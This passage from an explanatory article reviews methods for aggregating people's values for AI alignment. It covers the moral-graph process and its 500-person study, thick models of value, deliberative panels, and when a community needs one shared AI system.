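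1. A chatbot asks each participant how an AI should answer a difficult question, and what they pay attention to when they make similar choices themselves.
2. It writes a "values card" that lists those things. Honesty, for example, can become several cards. One is about admitting the limits of the evidence, and another is about choosing words that the listener won't misunderstand.
3. A language model writes short stories about people who move from one value to another, and participants say whether the person in the story became wiser.
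4. If most of them say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second for that context.
5. PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, scores the values. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values.

The cards divide values much more finely than splitting security in two does, and participants don't need to agree in advance on what a word like "honesty" means.

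Klingefjord and colleagues tested the process on 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three cases: a Christian girl asking for advice about abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or a request to describe the weapons used by the January 6 rioters. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had a fair place in the graph. The process also scored better on questions like these than two exercises in which 300 people each voted on statements, as in Collective Constitutional AI.

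The researchers hope the graph will bring expertise to the top without anyone choosing the experts. Among participants who had considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, that value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This is a single example, and people who oppose abortion might not accept that having considered one makes someone an expert.

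The stories may explain much of the high agreement. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants then judged whether it was one. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. Researchers could measure this effect by showing some participants a story in which the same person's values change in the opposite direction.

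The interviews may also remove real conflicts. In one conversation included in the paper, a participant called abortion murder, and the chatbot wrote a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. They accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot ended the interview there. The researchers present this as an example of finding the personal value beneath an ideological statement, but the card left out the part of the participant's view that conflicted with other people's.

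The moral graph also aggregates people's judgements of wisdom. A majority decides each arrow and PageRank combines the arrows, without recording how strongly people hold those judgements. Klingefjord and colleagues expect questions that are really about power to appear as cycles, and suggest using separate models or a vote for those. The town's dispute over cameras could easily be such a case, since neither camp has any obvious reason to call the other's priorities wiser.

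Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) combine the two lines of work in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They call for "thick models of value", which would record why people care about something and distinguish values from addictions and fads. A ranking that puts free speech above content moderation omits the reasons for that order, so people can't debate them. Edelman and colleagues concede that such models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

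### Talking it through

People can deliberate to agree on shared values without using a formal aggregation method or estimating anyone's weights beforehand. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest that a town without money for surveys could convene a panel of citizens to draft a shared value system. Discussion can bring out hidden arguments and lead people to compromise voluntarily. But the outcome depends on who takes part. Panels are prone to groupthink and polarisation, can't include a whole population, and may reach different conclusions from the same starting views.

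Many real processes combine discussion with aggregation. In the Delphi method, experts refine their judgements over several rounds of anonymous questionnaires, and an aggregation rule produces the final result. The Habermas Machine alternates between written critiques and votes. Discussion can make aggregation easier even when it doesn't produce agreement. If the two sides in a debate on gun ownership discover that by "security" one means personal security and the other public security, they can at least vote on the same two things.

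### Decisions that have to be single

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that whether people need a shared AI system depends on how much one group's system would affect people outside the group. If the effects are small, each group can run its own system with little loss. If they are large, failing to agree can lead to conflict or let some people benefit at others' expense. By this test, groups can use different chatbots to plan their own holidays, but they need a shared system for street cameras and public budgets, which affect every resident. Even a chatbot that lets users choose among several value systems needs one default for those who haven't chosen.

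In these cases, forming groups only postpones the aggregation. Suppose the town's groups of three and two each keep their own weights, and the council has to merge them. Freedom gets a weight of 0.57 if both groups count equally and 0.524, the average of the five citizens' weights, if they count by size. Whenever each group's weights are the average of its members' weights, merging the groups by size gives the average for the whole population, so grouping has no effect. Counting groups equally does change the result, but then the result depends on how many groups the method happens to find. With the 45 Dutch groups, someone alone in a group would count as much as everyone in the largest group together.

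Knowing about the groups can still lead to better decisions. A council that sees two firm camps behind an average can look for options that both would accept, such as the speed cameras. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest different policies for different areas if each group is concentrated in one place. The council can also divide a budget between the groups in proportion to their size. If none of this is possible, it still has to decide how much each camp counts.
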